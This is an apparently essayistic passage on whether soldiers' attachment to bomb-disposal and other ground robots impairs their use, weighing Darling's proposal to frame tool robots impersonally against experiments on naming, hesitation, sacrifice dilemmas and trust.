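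Attachment might also do some good. Wade kept Fido clean and its batteries charged, and Carpenter told Lin that attachment can make people want to keep an object in good condition. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval, in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, propose that anthropomorphism could improve communication between soldiers and autonomous military machines. They argue from theories of social cognition and discuss machines more autonomous than a PackBot, so the benefit to bomb-disposal teams is only a possibility. A commander would want to know whether better maintenance outweighs an occasional hesitation, but nobody has measured either.

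### Experiments on sacrificing robots

Psychologists have tested whether people will spare a robot at the expense of humans, though only in imaginary situations. Sari Nijssen and colleagues (2019) gave participants moral dilemmas in which a group of people would die unless the participant sacrificed one individual. According to a later paper, *Feeling with a robot*, the individual was either a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. Participants were less willing to sacrifice the individual when the researchers described it in humanlike terms, whatever it looked like.

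Nijssen drew a conclusion close to Darling's. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), an account of the study from Radboud University, she is concerned that a human-looking robot can cause feelings and behaviour that conflict with its function of helping us. The finding about appearance also means we can't reassure ourselves that nobody would spare a robot that looks like a small tank.

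But the humanlike description presented the robot as a conscious being with thoughts, pain and emotions. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, an article on the ethics and law of such choices, quotes the researchers' conclusion about people who "attribute affective capacities to robots". Carpenter's operators did not do this, at least when she asked them directly. If participants believe that the robot feels pain, sparing it is reasonable given what the experimenters told them. Darling's claim is about people who know that the robot feels nothing, and the experiment offers much less support for that claim. The experiment also only compared the effects of different descriptions, so its result doesn't mean that most participants let people die to save a robot.

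*The effect of conversation on altruism* summarizes an experiment by Riek and colleagues in which appearance mattered more. Participants watched film clips of a boy or one of four robots, ranging from a Roomba-like machine to a humanlike android. Some clips showed the character being treated cruelly. Asked which robot they would save in an earthquake, participants favoured the more humanlike ones and said they would take greater risks for them. By that measure, few people should be willing to rescue a bomb-disposal robot, which looks little like a human. However, people who say they would take such risks may not do so in a real earthquake.

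*One size fits all?* describes a 2021 follow-up in which Nijssen and colleagues tested something closer to everyday behaviour. Participants picked from sets of ordinary items, and the considerate option was to leave the only one of its kind so that the other party still had a choice. Making the robots more humanlike had no effect on how considerate people were to them, so we should be cautious about predicting from an imaginary dilemma that a soldier would risk his life for a humanlike robot. The two tasks are very different, though, and neither involves a machine that has protected the participant for months.

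A more useful experiment would give some trained operators a robot they had worked with for months and others an unfamiliar one, then record how long they took to send the robot forward in a realistic exercise and whether they went out to fetch it. No such study with soldiers seems to have appeared since Carpenter's interviews.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine could in principle supply better evidence, because soldiers there use ground robots for much more than bomb disposal. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in CNN's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that the machines regularly save soldiers' lives by evacuating casualties, carrying supplies and clearing mines, and increasingly fight. He also says aerial drones have made any movement near the front line almost deadly. Going out to recover a robot there would therefore be especially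 dangerous.

Tollast describes what the robots can do, not how their operators feel about them. Carpenter's interviews suggest reasons to expect either attachment or detachment. Her participants were more inclined to name a robot after a long time with it, so units that lose their robots quickly may never become fond of them. But the participants also felt affection for robots that had taken risks in their place, and a soldier whom a robot has carried to safety has at least as much reason to feel grateful.

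Heavy losses might also change how people think about the machines. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) predicts that people who learn that robots are dying in dangerous work will deny that the robots can understand the harm, and will then care less about them, because this spares people the discomfort of using them this way. However, the prediction concerns imaginary robots that are mentally and physically indistinguishable from humans. Soldiers who already regard a tracked vehicle as a machine have no such discomfort to avoid, so they could become detached simply because the next robot will probably be gone in a week.

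Casualty evacuation makes it harder to tell whether soldiers risk their lives to recover robots out of attachment. If a robot breaks down while carrying a wounded soldier, his comrades may go out under fire to reach it because they don't want to leave him behind. A count of dangerous recoveries in Ukraine would be weak evidence about attachment unless it separated these cases from recoveries of empty robots and recorded whether the unit had another robot to use.

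## Designing robots that are meant to be used as tools

Darling thinks designers should encourage people to bond with some robots and discourage them from bonding with others. She makes this case in "Who's Johnny?", a chapter of the 2017 collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* that she posted online in 2015.

Darling distinguishes between robots by their purpose. A social robot, such as a therapy aid or a teaching companion, works by engaging people emotionally, so a bond helps it do its job. A tool robot is valuable for the task it does, and a bond can get in the way during bomb disposal, search and rescue or surgery. In her conference proposal, Darling also warned that companies or governments could use people's attachment to social robots to manipulate them or invade their privacy.

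Darling told Lalji (2015), in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that her robot-law colleagues Neil Richards and Bill Smart want to discourage people from seeing any robot as more than a tool, because they fear the idea will spread into legal regulation. Darling said that whether to discourage this view depends on the robot.

Darling proposes separating the two kinds of robot by framing, which is how a robot is presented to people, for example with a personal name and a story or as a piece of equipment. Changing the robot itself is often impractical. A field robot has to move in whatever way gets it over the ground, so engineers have little freedom to make its movement less lifelike. Its shape may be just as hard to change. Many robots resemble animals because animals' bodies work well, and Darling told Lalji it would be sad to make robots less efficient only to make them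 less evocative. A name or a description is easy to change, so she suggested that the military describe its robots only in non-personified terms and train soldiers not to personify them.

### Frank and the mallet

Her evidence that framing works comes from an experiment by Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. They recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and showed them a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect, either scuttling around or lying still. The experimenter then put it on a hidden magnet to hold it in place, took out a mallet and told the participant to hit it.

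Before that, about a third of the participants read a story about a robot called Frank, who was "really friendly" but got "distracted easily", and whose favourite colour was red. Another third read a story in which the toy had no name and was called "this object". It had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing.

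The researchers used video to time how long each person hesitated before striking. They counted a refusal as one second longer than the longest measured hesitation. People who had read nothing waited 3.5 seconds on average, while those who had read about Frank waited 5.4 seconds and those who had read about the unnamed object with a history waited 6.1. Hesitation times didn't differ reliably between the two stories.

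The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to empathize. Those who scored above the median on "empathic concern", a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated for 6.4 seconds, against 3.6 for the rest. This suggests that people didn't hesitate only because a robot with a story seemed more valuable, since that would give compassionate people no obvious reason to wait longer. Among people who saw a motionless toy, those with more empathic concern hesitated longer only if they had read a story. Darling told Lalji that people with little empathy "didn't care either way". If she is right, the same label would affect some operators much more than others.

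The experiment gives less support to her advice on bomb-disposal robots than it first seems to. The stories made a large difference when the toy lay still, raising the average from 2.6 seconds to 6.5. But bomb-disposal robots move, and when the toy moved, the averages were 4.4 seconds without a story and 5.1 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants may have disliked the insect-like movement, or that the toy's simple behaviour disappointed people who had just read about Frank. Those explanations may not apply to a PackBot, but in that case the experiment is weak evidence about PackBots either way. The overall effect of the stories was also only just significant, on tests for an effect in one direction, and the researchers found the large difference for motionless toys in a follow-up analysis.

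The result for the unnamed object poses the biggest problem for the remedy. The object had no personality either, yet people hesitated over it for as long as they did over Frank. A bomb-disposal robot acquires a history just by doing its job, and Scooby-Doo's team painted its history on its head. Even if an army forbade names, soldiers could still know which robot had been with them on which road.

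### Two ways to issue the same robot

Suppose an army buys two identical tracked robots. One is called Unit 0417 and comes with a card that lists its weight, battery life and reach and tells the team to treat it as expendable. The other is called Max. It has eyes painted on its camera mast, and its card says that Max has been with the company since spring and hates stairs.

If Darling is right, an operator will readily send a robot called Unit 0417 towards a bomb but may hesitate to send one called Max, particularly if the operator is compassionate. If the robot gets stuck in the open, the team will be more tempted to go out and fetch it if it is called Max.

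*Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used a simulation to test how personifying a robot affects the people who work with it. The study involved researchers from the University of South Australia and the US Air Force Academy. Teams with a personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it in danger of destruction, according to HR Career's *robot emotion assessed*. Mark Billinghurst, one of the researchers, said these participants also took on more work and "were willing to take more personal risks" (*Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates*, Australia's Science Channel).

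This is better evidence for Darling's worry than the war stories, because the researchers compared teams and measured what they did. It also gives some reason to doubt the operators who told Carpenter that danger to a robot didn't affect their decisions. But a bomb in a simulation can't hurt anyone, and people who accept a simulated risk for a robot might be much less willing to risk real injury.

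A name like Max would have advantages too. Darling told Lalji that hospital staff are more forgiving of a boxy delivery robot if it has a plate reading "Emily". In Hidden Brain's *Could You Kill A Robot*, the robot is Betsy, and staff say Betsy made a mistake where they might have complained about a stupid machine. A delivery robot is as much a tool as a PackBot, so a rule against naming tools would lose a benefit that Darling herself describes.

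Forgiving a robot's faults is less desirable when the robot handles explosives. An operator who attributes a drifting arm to Max's personality may be slower to report the fault. The division between tool robots and social robots therefore seems too coarse. It would be more useful to ask what fondness for a robot would lead people to do in a particular job. People in a hospital might tolerate a late delivery, whereas a bomb-disposal team might protect a robot it needs to be ready to lose.

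### Soldiers supply their own names

The main problem with neutral framing is that soldiers named the PackBot and the TALON even though both robots arrived looking much more like Unit 0417 than like Max.

Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, use "anthropomorphism" for human qualities that users perceive in a robot and "anthropomimesis" for human-like features that developers design into it. Max's painted eyes are anthropomimesis. The TALON that Brady called Elly and coaxed along had hardly any human-like features for its designers to remove, so an army that wants soldiers to see such a robot differently has to influence the soldiers rather than rely on redesigning it.

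Axelsson and Shevlin also want the distinction to help assign responsibility. They would hold designers responsible for reactions that follow directly from aggressively human-like design, and hold users more responsible for idiosyncratic reactions. But many of Carpenter's participants named their bomb-disposal robots, so doing this is hardly idiosyncratic. An army that knows its soldiers are likely to name their robots can't reasonably treat the consequences as peculiar to each soldier.

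Training might not change the habit much. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applies a psychological theory of anthropomorphism to soldiers who work with machines. The theory predicts that soldiers will be most inclined to humanize a machine when their survival depends on their team's cohesion, or when they feel isolated and want company. A bomb-disposal tour fits those conditions fairly well. Johnson acknowledges that much of his discussion is speculative because few unclassified military studies exist. Still, I expect a ban on names would be easier to enforce in paperwork than in soldiers' conversations, and the report's evidence includes no example of an army that has tried one.

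In the interview where she recommended the training, Darling told Lalji that movement was probably "the big driver" of people's emotional responses and that she wasn't sure how far anyone could offset it. Her toy experiment found no overall effect of movement, but it doesn't settle the question, because a toy insect buzzing around a small enclosure is a poor substitute for a robot that drives up to a bomb in a soldier's place.

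### Robots with legs and hands

The US military has also considered making bomb-disposal robots more humanlike. Carpenter's *Just Doesn't Look Right* examined what might happen if bomb-disposal teams got robots that walked on two legs and responded to voice and gesture. Such a robot could move through places built for people, take munitions apart more dexterously and communicate more easily with its team. But Carpenter warned that a humanlike design could complicate how the team saw the robot, whether as a tool, a team member, a pet or an extension of the operator.

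A walking robot with hands that obeys spoken orders is a hard case for Darling because its humanlike features would serve the task. Designers couldn't remove its legs and hands the way they could remove painted eyes, so they would have to rely on framing alone to persuade soldiers that it is just equipment. They could at least separate the features the job needs, which may include hands for working on a fuse, from those it probably doesn't, such as a face.

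Carpenter also says in ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016) that robots are tools, "but they are tools that sometimes hold meaning" for the people who use them. Jed's wish for a full human avatar is a good example, since he wanted a humanlike robot he could work through, not a companion.

### Does framing work outside the toy experiment?

Darling's remedy works only if framing has a fairly reliable effect, and researchers have since had trouble finding one in experiments. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues introduced a fluffy robot to 22 young children as either a new friend or a machine. The children's gaze differed somewhat between the groups, and more parents in the "friend" group said their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual. But children in the "friend" group were no more likely to say goodbye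 to the robot, and the two groups gave similar answers when an adult interrupted the robot's turn in a game to put it away in a box. With so few children, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues showed 77 people online a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with one of two descriptions. The description meant to suggest more of a mind clearly led people to attribute more of one to the robot. The effect disappeared when people played a puzzle game with the physical robot. Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that it is harder to isolate one influence in a real interaction, where people take in much more than the description. The same thing may have happened with the Hexbug, whose story mattered less once it moved. If so, what an army tells an operator about a robot on the first day could have very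 little effect after months of driving it.

*Feeling with a robot* tested whether the way a robot is described affects people's empathy for it in a cooperative task. In the online study, 180 people solved a puzzle by following video instructions from either a humanoid robot or an industrial arm. Half read a personal story about the robot, named "Charlie", and half read a technical description. Afterwards they could sign a petition to get the robot a new sensor, write in its guestbook, or leave. In the Charlie group, 57 of 90 people signed or wrote something, compared with 54 of 90 in the technical group. The story didn't make people rate the robot as more humanlike either, so it may have been too weak. Participants' tendency to anthropomorphize did predict their empathy, but it explained only about a tenth of the variation.

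In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphizing Robots* (Onnasch and Roesler, 2019), people cooperated with a NAO robot and were then asked for donations to save it from malfunctioning. Those who had read a humanlike description of the robot were less willing to donate than those who had read a functional one. The difference disappeared in a second study, where the researchers spelled out what the robot contributed to the task. A functional description may therefore remind people why a machine is worth keeping. Unit 0417's card could do the same for a bomb-disposal team, though a team that protects a robot because it is useful should stop protecting it when doing so would put a person at risk.

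### What a name might gain

Presenting robots as humanlike could still be worth the risk if it made people work better with them. Sangseok You and his colleagues studied 57 teams, each with two people and two robots, and found that people performed better when they were strongly attached to the robots. In University of Michigan's *Humans and robots*, You recommends that companies like Amazon encourage some attachment. In its account of the military simulation, University of South Australia (2019) similarly says that a robot needs to be accepted as a teammate before it can be fully integrated into a team, although the same research showed people protecting personified robots.

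Studies of whether humanlike features increase trust in robots have had mixed results. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 33 people passed an automated vehicle in a narrow corridor and reported more trust when a humanlike dummy driver sat on top.

 

By contrast, in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) surveyed 228 people and found that they trusted technical-looking production robots more than humanlike ones. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, Roesler (2023) had 51 people work with a robot that made a mistake and found that humanlike framing made no difference to their general trust in it.

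Even if the gains are real, bomb-disposal teams probably need them less than factories do. Warehouse workers may have to be persuaded to accept a robot, while bomb-disposal operators already have an excellent reason to want one. Sari Nijssen, who ran the experiments on sacrificing robots, makes a similar distinction to Darling's. In IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?*, she says a robot in an operating theatre or factory should be functional and not look human, and she contrasts these places with schools and nursing homes.

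According to Duke Sanford, Darling later gave a lecture at Duke University in which she described research showing that eyes, names and voices can backfire if a robot doesn't behave as people expect. By then she was leading a research team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute. In BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant*, she describes a likely example she had seen in a grocery store. The store's robot, Marty, looked for spills on the floor, and customers disliked it despite its googly eyes and friendly name. A team might grow too fond of Max, or might resent Max more than Unit 0417 whenever the robot lost its connection.

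Darling told the Duke audience that no standards compel designers to think about such choices. An army can set its own requirements when it buys robots, and some of those requirements needn't involve names or faces. Brady, for example, didn't want to learn a new robot's quirks. If every robot's controls felt the same and there was a spare in the truck, the team would have less reason to protect any one robot, even if the soldiers had named it.
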